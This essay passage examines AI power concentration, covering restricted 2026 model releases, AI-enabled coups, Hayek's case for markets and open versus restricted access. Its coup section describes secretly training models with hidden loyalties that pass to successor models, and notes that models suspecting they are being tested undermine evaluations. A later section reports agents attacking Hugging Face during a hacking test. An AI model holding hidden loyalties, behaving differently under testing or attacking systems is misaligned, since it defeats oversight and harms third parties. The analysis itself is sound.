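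## The power of those who keep the strongest AI to themselves

Davidson describes how one country could outgrow the rest and stay ahead, partly by refusing to sell its best technology abroad. AI companies already keep some of their strongest models from most of their customers. Anyone who wants to buy access to these models needs the company's approval as well as money, which gives the company a power that ordinary sellers don't have.

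A company can withhold AI by using a model only internally, or by giving it to a few partners first. It can also sell the same model with strict safeguards for the public and looser ones for customers it has vetted.

Outsiders know least about how AI companies use their own models internally. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports Google's claim that Gemini 4 Argon helped raise the number of code changes submitted by AI agents inside the company by more than 35 per cent. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, the independent testing group METR found that internal models roughly double the speed of Anthropic's AI progress, though with many uncertainties. If that is right, a company that kept such a model to itself for six months would make about as much progress in that time as it previously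 made in a year.

### Restricted releases in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't put it on general sale. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the company's reason was that the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic gave access to the members of a new scheme, Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports nearly 50 original partners and about 150 organisations invited later. The original partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to WaveSpeedAI's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*.

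In June Anthropic began selling one model under two names. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 passed most questions about cybersecurity, chemistry and biology to an older model, while Claude Mythos 5 answered more of them itself for a small group of approved users. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September and with version 5.2 of both on 9 November.

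Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same basic price, 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens, unlike versions that sellers create to charge richer customers more. Which model customers get depends on who they are and what they want it for. The public loses little outside the restricted fields. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

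Even in cybersecurity, the restricted model's advantage is hard to measure. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of a set of known software flaws, compared with 81.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic says the two models are roughly level on its other tests of this ability.

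The American government has also influenced who may use these models. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time after its launch. Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations after the government approved this and lifted export controls.

Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August because it couldn't rule out that the model could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. The version of Astra on general sale refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to selected customers of a programme called Daybreak Red. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* names Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the first users. OpenAI says the programme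 is meant to help defenders find flaws before attackers do. It is also backing a $1 billion scheme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services that have little money.

Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue, the tier for most defenders, leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Figures for an earlier model support their complaint. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports an OpenAI test of advanced requests in which the specialised model behind Daybreak Red completed 95 per cent. The general model completed 2 per cent through Daybreak Blue and 1.5 per cent with its ordinary safeguards, so approval for the lower tier made almost no difference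 for this kind of work.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave it only to governments and trusted partners in its Fairwind programme while it continued testing. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google forbids these partners to resell or share their access. Google opened Argon to developers and paying subscribers on 13 October. It then released Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger model, in much the same way. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* attributes the staged release to the risk of people misusing the model's ability to find and exploit flaws.

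| Restricted model | First restricted release | Comparable model on general sale | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 63 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | The same model, 13 October | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | The same model, 10 November | 13 days |

At the start of December 2026, anyone who could pay was able to use Argon, Carbon, Astra and Fable 5.2. Anthropic still sold full access to Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it had vetted, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Cyber. For most work, then, the chosen partners had a head start of two to nine weeks, which could be worth a lot to a trading firm but very little to an accountant.

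The restrictions have probably done some good. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. The search reportedly cost 1.2 million dollars, less than 1,300 dollars per flaw, and OpenAI reported the flaws so that they could be fixed. Outsiders have not verified all of this, but anyone who could run such a search at that price and kept the results secret could have broken into a great many computers.

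Vetting also lets the company watch its customers. By default, Anthropic keeps what Mythos users send and receive for 30 days to check for misuse. A security firm that needs Mythos has to show much of its work to Anthropic, which sells a security product of its own.

### When a coup needs few accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider what a few people could do with AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. They think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup with such AI, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

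Their argument begins with the fact that nobody seizes or keeps power alone. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers acted slowly and reluctantly, and lawmakers got into the building and voted the decree down within hours. Civil servants can also delay an unlawful order or leak it to the press, and judges can block it.

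A simplified example illustrates this protection. Suppose a plot needs the help of 100 people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently and one refusal is enough to stop the plot, its chance of success is 0.6 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only five people, the chance rises to 77 per cent. In reality, people are influenced by what others do, and a coup can survive some refusals, so the example shows only the direction of the change.

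Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove the need for accomplices. One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. If a president could replace soldiers and officials with machines that obeyed only the president, nobody in the chain of command would be left to refuse orders. The same could happen inside an AI company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Their threat helped the leader that time, but employees would have had little influence for or against him if AI had been doing the research.

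Someone at a developer might also secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the model would behave normally while ministries and armies came to depend on it. Because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, the model could pass this hidden loyalty on to later ones. Unlike a single soldier who secretly belonged to a faction, a widely used model would have the same loyalty in every copy.

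Inspectors would have to find such a loyalty by testing, and tests are becoming harder to trust. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such suspicion makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it isn't evidence that either model has a hidden loyalty.

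The third danger is exclusive access. Senior people in a company or government could use capabilities that nobody else had to gain influence until they were strong enough to take over. This danger applies to restricted releases, because the people who decide who gets a model's full abilities can usually use those abilities themselves. But giving a model to 200 outside organisations spreads access more widely than keeping it inside the company would. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) recommend sharing frontier systems with several stakeholders, setting rules against misuse and auditing systems for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

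There are reasons to doubt that a coup of this kind is close. No army can yet replace most of its soldiers with machines, and exclusive access is hard to keep. On a test of exploiting software flaws, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent and Google's Carbon, with its usual safeguards off, scored 54.8 per cent. The companies reported these figures themselves and may have run the test differently, but the results suggest that neither company was the only one with this ability. As long as several companies have similarly capable models, a government or an opposition could turn to another supplier for help against a plot. Having other suppliers would protect people less if AI research sped up enough for a lead of a few months to become decisive.

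AI could also make coups harder. If a developer reliably trained a model to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, every copy would refuse, whereas some soldiers might go along. But whoever controls the training could remove this behavior, and outsiders might not notice.

A commenter on the LessWrong version, *AI-enabled coups*, raises another problem for the plotters, which is that they might lose power to the AI itself. They would have to trust it to take power for them and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. This risk might deter a prudent plotter, but a reckless one who went ahead would make matters worse for everyone.

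### Hayek's case for markets, and what AI does to it

Power could also become concentrated without a plot, simply because large organisations worked better when the centre made the decisions. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, gives the classic reason to expect them to work worse. Hayek argued that a planning board could never get the information it needed to run an economy, in reply to economists who thought a board with enough information could do it. Much of that information is what particular people know about their own time and place. A shipper, for example, knows which vessels are about to sail half empty.

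Markets solve the problem through prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know about the mine. No planner has to collect what each manufacturer knows about its alternatives to tin.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens both parts of this argument. AI can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, for example by learning from sales records or transcripts of skilled employees at work. It can also process far more information than any manager or committee.

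They show what follows for ownership with a model of a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. A manager who owns her café works harder to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with the chain. If only she can have that knowledge, she should own the café. If headquarters can have it too, owning both cafés lets it coordinate them, and central ownership is certain to be more efficient when

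λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of an extra unit of a café manager's effort, and α is the fraction of the uncoordinated value that she could produce without headquarters. The left-hand side is her incentive under central ownership and the right-hand side is her incentive as an owner, leaving out a term common to both. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés. If α is 0.2, λ has to be greater than 1.6.

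With N cafés, of which headquarters can process information from only K, and with all managers alike, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is still 0.2. If headquarters can handle ten of them, coordination has to make effort about 12 times as valuable before central ownership is sure to be better. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. So better information processing alone could change who ought to own the cafés.

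Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that retailers began to centralise long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and headquarters staff decided what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from roughly half to a third. These cases show that information technology can favour central control, although cheap imports and large suburban stores must also have caused part of the decline of small shops.

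Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that the knowledge could instead move from the center to local managers. Staff at a café chain's headquarters know about marketing and supply, for example, while the local manager largely follows a manual. A manager whose AI could forecast demand and manage stock might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also sees no reason to think that powerful AI would spread more slowly than the internet or the mobile phone did.

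The disagreement depends partly on how companies sell AI. Goldfarb's independents have a real chance of competing if they can buy the same models as the chains. If the best models go only to large organisations, the chain becomes able to coordinate hundreds of shops, while the independent gains much less. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's result could hold even with equal access, because one café's AI doesn't have the sales records of the other 99.

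Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions would stay local, because people may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, a distant computer can be too slow when milliseconds matter, and the law may require a human decision. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy. They also note that AI systems would make the world harder to predict, so Hayek's problem would get harder even as computers got better at solving it.

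Hayek also objected to planning on political grounds, arguing in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that whoever controls the economy controls the means people need for almost everything they want to do. Better computers don't answer that objection. In the slides for their paper, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) expect centralised firms to gain political power through lobbying, control of the media and weaker trade unions.

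### One government project or several companies

If a few people control very powerful AI, it matters whether they answer to a government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028, and argued that it should. He thought private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies. He also thought superintelligence would be a decisive military technology, and that chief executives should not control it, just as companies should not own nuclear weapons. A government project, he argued, would be subject to a chain of command, the courts and the constitution, and with a secure lead over China it could slow down when safety required it. He expected the government to work with AI companies much as it does with defence contractors, and not necessarily to nationalise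 them.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found the overall answer very unclear but leaned against a single project because it would concentrate power. Merging the Western AI companies would end the race among them but might make China race harder. A single project might be easier to guard, or it might become a more attractive target, and a government can help several companies with security without merging them. With several projects, no single group has all the strongest AI, and each can expose or oppose another.

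Aschenbrenner is right that elected governments have a better claim to such power than chief executives do. But checks on government such as courts and a chain of command depend on officials and officers whom AI might replace. Those checks could weaken just as a single project put the strongest AI and the armed forces under the same leadership, so such a project would need new checks before it started. Rival companies check one another, though competition may leave them less time for safety and give them more reason to sell to careless buyers.

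### What outsiders can check

Outside experts examine some models before release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2, as did two other organisations, METR and Frontier Design. Google takes part in a voluntary American scheme for testing models before release. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but not what a company's leaders ask it to do afterwards.

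California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. But the law defines a catastrophe as mass casualties or very costly damage from a single incident, so a company could quietly use its best model to gain influence over a government and still comply fully.

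On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee it. An auditor with real access could look for hidden loyalties, or notice that a few executives were using a model without its safeguards.

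But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", though no court can enforce it. A company that ignored it could lose the government's goodwill but would break no law, and nobody could use the accord to force the company to give outsiders access to a withheld model or to stop using one internally. The accord offers even less protection against a president who wanted exclusive access to the strongest AI, because the president's own appointee would oversee the accord.

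## Whether open sale or concentrated control is the greater danger

The White House accord gives outsiders little power over companies that keep their strongest AI to themselves. Letting anyone buy the strongest models would reduce those companies' power, but a few buyers would use them to harm people. Writers who take both dangers seriously disagree about which is greater, and some think the number of suppliers and buyers matters less than competition or the law.

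### The case for letting many people have it

Most people don't want to hurt anyone, so if everyone has strong AI, the many who want to stop an attack have far more of it in total than the few who want to carry one out. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023), a data scientist who co-founded the research group fast.ai, defended wide access against proposals to license and monitor AI developers. He expected licensing to leave the public with limited versions of AI while governments and large companies kept the full ones. He feared this could undo some of the gains of the Enlightenment, when knowledge and political power spread beyond a small elite.

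In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He calls this defensive accelerationism. By this standard, spreading a technology is safe only if defence keeps the advantage. In 2025 he also proposed preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency, with several international bodies sharing control.

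Sam Altman thinks AI could go badly wrong if people lose control of it or if one person, company or country becomes far too powerful, and he would rather have several competing AI efforts, according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*. In October 2026 he told the podcast Cheeky Pint that he would prefer "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to a single, vastly more intelligent one. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the interview, Parekh (2026) explains that Altman considers society robust because many people keep one another in check, and that he hopes many AIs would do the same.

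In the Cheeky Pint transcript *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), Altman gives a recent example of what defenders can do with AI. Models had just found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. He says many more flaws will turn up, because people haven't yet used the models to check most of the code on the internet. He expects engineers to use the same models to redesign software so that it is harder to attack.

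But a trillion AIs could all belong to one company. If they were copies of the same GPT model, OpenAI could change or withdraw all of them, and they might be poor at catching one another's mistakes. Altman's preferred future would also require many of the tokens his company sells. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist and novelist Naam (2026) makes a better case by distinguishing between having many AIs and having many developers. He thinks several competing companies with closed models are much safer than one, and that open-weight models add further protection. He says he would reconsider if he believed a single model could by itself pose a real risk of human extinction.

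### When one buyer is enough

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is about technologies that would meet something like Naam's exception. He imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today. Billions of well-meaning people with the same weapon couldn't protect the cities.

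Nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make, but Bostrom sees no reason to expect that every dangerous future invention will be. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, some discovery will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating governments. He doesn't claim to have proved this, but he thinks nobody should be confident it is false.

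*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes treating advanced AI somewhat like the ingredients of nuclear weapons. Governments would track the most powerful chips and block smuggling. Developers would protect their models' parameters from theft and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. This would keep the strongest AI from terrorists, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't want one country to have a monopoly on it. They expect rival states to sabotage any projects that seek one, and think fear of sabotage would deter them.

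Whether defenders can keep up depends on the kind of attack. A programmer can fix a software flaw once and send the correction to millions of computers. A vaccine takes longer to develop, and people have to receive it one by one while the infection spreads. Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028* reports that Altman told a summit in India in February 2026 that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". But in the same speech he warned that increasingly capable open-source models for biology could help people create new pathogens, according to Outlook Business' *By 2028, More of the World's Intellectual Capacity*.

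Unlike uranium, a model's parameters are a file and can be copied for almost nothing. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so restricting today's closed models gains little time unless governments also stop developers, including Chinese ones, from releasing comparable models. Governments can control chips more easily, though smugglers have already taken hundreds of thousands of them to China.

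### Who guards the restricted AI

Keeping a dangerous ability from the wrong people requires someone to decide who may have it, watch how they use it and stop everyone else from building their own. Whoever does this gains power over the others. They also usually have the unrestricted AI themselves, and that exclusive access could help a small group stage a coup.

In a June 2026 thread quoted by Willison (2026), Howard objected that Anthropic, which he considered the leading laboratory at the time, was using its best model for its own frontier research and had said it would obstruct others who tried to do the same. He argued that a company that wants AI progress to slow down should not use its best model this way, because doing so advances the frontier and increases the company's lead. Howard doesn't want a slowdown and would rather give everyone access.

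His test is useful because it separates restrictions that protect the public from those that mainly protect the company's lead. A rule against designing pathogens passes the test if it also binds the company's own staff. But a company may need some unrestricted access to learn what its model can do or to fix flaws before attackers find them, so applying every limit to insiders could make the public less safe.

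Bostrom recognises that the surveillance he proposes, which could stop any individual from causing a catastrophe, could also help a dictator stay in power. He thinks it might still be worth having if the alternative were the end of civilisation. The argument for restriction is therefore strongest for the narrow set of abilities that could cause a disaster of that size, and much weaker for AI in general.

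### When rivals can't afford to hold back

Some writers fear competition more than malicious buyers or powerful owners. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a future in which companies hand management over to AI because it is faster, and those that keep human managers lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, in goods and services that people hardly understand, and eventually use up resources people need to survive. Nobody chooses this outcome, and by the time people recognise the danger, they depend too heavily on the companies to stop them.

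Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the result stays the same whichever companies or AI systems take part. If a cautious company withdraws, another takes its place. Having many suppliers gives no protection against this, because each is under the same pressure.

How quickly a cautious company loses market share depends on how much caution slows its growth. If it starts with half the market and grows by 10 per cent a year while its only rival grows by 15, it still has 29 per cent of the market after 20 years. If the rival grows by 50 per cent a year, the cautious company ends up with about 0.2 per cent. Critch's scenario therefore depends on human managers slowing a company's growth a great deal, as they might if AI made decisions in seconds that took people weeks.

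Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, made a similar argument in an October 2026 Harvard lecture, adapted as OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*. He was speaking for himself, not the company. The title refers to his impression that many people in the AI industry expect humans to lose their leading role but seldom say so.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame the economy's goals as well as the competition. They argue that AI developed in pursuit of endless growth will tend to serve that aim even when it conflicts with human wellbeing. They want societies to aim for enough instead of the maximum, limit the resources the economy uses, and favour AI tools over agents that act on their own. This criticism would apply to a single profit-seeking supplier too. But governments can race without a profit motive, as the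 United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, and a country that accepted limits alone might fall behind those that didn't.

The best-known reply to Critch came from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. He argued that if each company's AI served its owners properly, it would warn them of the coming disaster and help them agree on how to avoid it. A failure as complete as the one Critch describes would therefore suggest that the AI wasn't serving its owners properly. This is a good reply about human extinction, which would be bad for the owners too, but it is less reassuring for people who own nothing, because the owners might be content with an arrangement that left everyone else poor.

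In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all delayed or restricted strong models without losing their place in the market, which also shows that rivals can hold back to some extent. But most of the delays lasted only weeks, and customers could buy other strong models in the meantime, so this doesn't show that a company could survive holding back for years.

Ending the race altogether would require someone with authority over the racers. In October 2026 Altman described three possibilities to his employees, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*, a Brazilian summary of the story, gives the details:

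| Proposal | Who would have the strongest AI | Where the power would lie |
|---|---|---|
| An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities | Several developers | With inspectors and the governments behind them |
| A joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre | The merged laboratory, which could share models with member countries | With whoever governs the laboratory |
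| One company uses self-improving AI to get ahead and shuts its rivals out | That company | With the company's leaders |

Altman reportedly seemed to favour the agency and called the last possibility "terrible". An agency could set the same limits for every developer and let them compete within those limits. But it would need the power to inspect companies in rival countries, and governments could try to use the agency against foreign competitors.

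### Laws, customers and the balance of power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both sides pay too much attention to who has the model. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organisations and laws have to change first. They expect people to stay in control during that time and want governments to make society more resilient to attacks and mistakes.

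Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to stop strong AI from spreading, because they think these concentrate power and create single points of failure while society neglects its other defences. Phishing is one of their examples. The text of a persuasive email may be the same whether it is used to advertise shoes or steal passwords, so the model that writes it can't distinguish the two. An email filter can check who sent it and where its links lead, which helps however many companies supply AI. Narayanan, Howard and the philosopher Seth Lazar had already argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks of a technology usually come from the people who control it.

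The AI researcher Matthew Barnett expects customers and regulators to influence how AI systems behave more than the personal values of the people who build them, because companies that ignore their customers lose business and companies that ignore the law risk punishment. If he is right, governments should worry less about whether Altman is a good man and more about the market he works in. Barnett accepts that developers' values would matter more if high costs left only a few companies, or if a government took over AI development.

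If the argument about gradual disempowerment is right, customers and laws would become weaker safeguards once companies and governments no longer needed people's work. Institutions can also be slow, and if AI transforms the economy in a few years instead of decades, people will have less time to build the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball says he thinks no company or small group of companies should control the economy, but also that no individual should be able to harm thousands of people easily. He wants the law to help individuals and small organisations where it can, and to limit collective action to a few serious risks. The essay doesn't explain who would choose those risks, and whoever did would have a good deal of power.

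Measures meant to reduce the dangers of open sale can easily concentrate control. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile review of Ball's Harvard lecture, reports that he considered limiting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The reviewer objects that this would create a government-backed monopoly, probably including Ball's own employer. The objection to such measures is fair, though the review may misrepresent what Ball wants.

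### A market with many buyers and few owners

People can buy access to an AI model without getting a copy of it. Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguishes releasing a model, so that others can run it themselves, from deploying it in a product or through an API. The largest American companies mostly deploy their models. Howard points out that a law restricting releases would therefore barely affect these companies and might help them, since it would mainly burden developers of open-weight models.

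A company that deploys a model can refuse a customer, watch for misuse and correct a fault for everyone at once. This makes open sale safer than open release if the main danger is malicious users. But the same control could let three companies decide what AI does for a billion people who use it every day. High fixed costs, scarce computing power and AI that speeds up its makers' research could reduce the number of suppliers further, even if none of them turned a customer away.

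Open sale only partly addresses the worry about concentrated power. Customers gain new abilities but still depend on the seller, who may keep a stronger model for internal use. Open-weight models reduce this dependence, but their developers give up control over misuse.

### Three holders or a thousand

A common objection to spreading powerful AI is that each additional holder adds another chance of disaster. Suppose three organisations hold a very powerful AI, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of misusing it gravely. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one grave misuse in a year is

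1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%.

Now suppose a thousand organisations hold it and each is a hundred times less likely to misuse it, with a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent. The chance of at least one grave misuse is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Over ten years the figures rise to 26 and 63 per cent. Because there are so many more of them, the thousand holders would be as safe as the three only if each were about 330 times less likely to misuse the AI than one of the three.

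Three holders could still be more dangerous than a thousand, because their misuses may be more severe. On average there would be 0.03 misuses a year with three holders and 0.1 with a thousand, so the three would be the greater danger overall if a misuse by one of them did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a misuse by one of the thousand. That could easily be the case if one of the three used the AI to seize a government, while one of the thousand could only rob a bank before the others responded.

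It also matters how long the harm lasts. If society repairs the damage from a cyberattack in a year but a dictatorship lasts a century, the dictatorship does a hundred times as much harm, assuming each year is equally bad. Duration doesn't always favour open sale, though, since an engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be permanent.

Wide access may also improve defence. If the other holders stopped four out of five attempts, the yearly chance that one of the thousand holders succeeded would fall from 9.5 to about 2 per cent, which is lower than the chance with three holders. If the attack were a pathogen that nobody could stop in time, the chance would stay at 9.5 per cent.

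Finally, the calculation assumes that holders act independently. If a thousand companies use the same model, a hidden fault could affect all of them at once. In the extreme case, where either all cause a disaster or none does, the yearly chance of any disaster would be only 0.01 per cent, but a thousand disasters would happen together and nobody would have a sound system to respond with. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also warns that failures may be correlated when important institutions share models or infrastructure.

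Having many AI agents doesn't guarantee that they will restrain one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Ball cites the incident as a reason to doubt that decentralisation solves every problem. But the agents came from one company, so the incident is weaker evidence of how rival companies' AI would behave.

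Open sale by three companies could combine both risks, since the three suppliers would still hold the full model and a thousand customers would also have access to it. If all the risks were independent and the percentages stayed the same, the yearly chance of at least one grave misuse would be about 12 per cent. The figure would be lower if customers could resist a supplier or if suppliers blocked dangerous customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* advises against putting all the dangers into one equation for risk, because different dangers respond to different safeguards.

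### What 272 experts thought

The percentages above are invented, but Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts for real estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

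The experts rated the severity of only those risks they knew well among the 24 in the AI Risk Repository, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy around the world.

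They did this twice. In one scenario, governments and companies carried on as before. In the other, they took practical and cost-effective measures against the risks of AI. These are the four risks with the highest average severity if nothing changed:

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
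| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Power centralisation came fourth, but a difference of 0.02 points is too small to matter. Its estimated chance of catastrophe was between those for competition and for weapons and cyberattacks, the category that covers deliberate misuse. The uncertainty ranges for power centralisation (12.1 to 24.8 per cent) and for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1 to 27.5 per cent) overlap heavily. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, they chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent of experts) and power centralisation (23.5 per cent) most often.

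The experts expected practical measures to help most with competition, where the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by more than half. They were less hopeful about power centralisation. One explained that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical measures alone can't easily reverse this. But each expert could imagine different measures, so the figures don't show that any particular policy would work.

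The estimates are also probably too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. The experts disagreed especially strongly about the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation, which has no close historical precedent. The category combines concentrated power with unfair distribution, so an expert might have been thinking of a dictatorship or lost income.

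The experts in the study judged misuse and concentrated power to be about equally serious, so it is hard to dismiss either side's fear as eccentric. The study didn't compare the danger of selling AI widely with the danger of restricting it.

### When each danger is greater

Open sale is the greater danger when a single customer could do enormous and irreversible harm before anyone could respond. Detailed help with making a pandemic pathogen is the clearest case. Few customers have a legitimate need for it, and even a large number of laboratories might not be able to contain a pathogen that one customer released. An open-weight release is riskier still, because the developer couldn't withdraw the model after the first attack.

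Concentrated control is the greater danger when society can limit or repair the harm a customer could do, but the few who control the AI could use it to escape the law. The danger grows as their lead lengthens and as they become able to replace more officials and workers with AI, and it is worse if outsiders can't inspect what they do. Two or three suppliers are safer than one only if they are willing to oppose one another. If they agreed on whom to exclude, customers would be no better off than under a monopoly.

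Competition becomes the main danger when suppliers would lose a lot by holding back and no common rule binds them. Adding suppliers could then make matters worse, even if all of them meant well. A rule that bound them all would help without requiring them to merge.

One model can fall under several of these descriptions at once, since it may be able to do accounts, find software flaws and design pathogens. A company could sell accounting to everyone, give defenders a short head start in finding software flaws, and withhold pathogen design even from most of its own staff. The head starts in 2026 were too short to give the chosen users much lasting power. The same restrictions would be much more dangerous if one company were years ahead of its rivals.

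## Ways to share income, ownership and access

Proposals to help a clerk who has lost her wages and owns no shares would give her part of the income from AI, part of its ownership, or access to it. Limits on who may use a dangerous ability would not help her. Most of these proposals respond to the fifth premise, that an equalising force is missing, by trying to supply one. They differ in cost, in who could block them, and in how much power they give to whoever runs them.

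### Taxing capital

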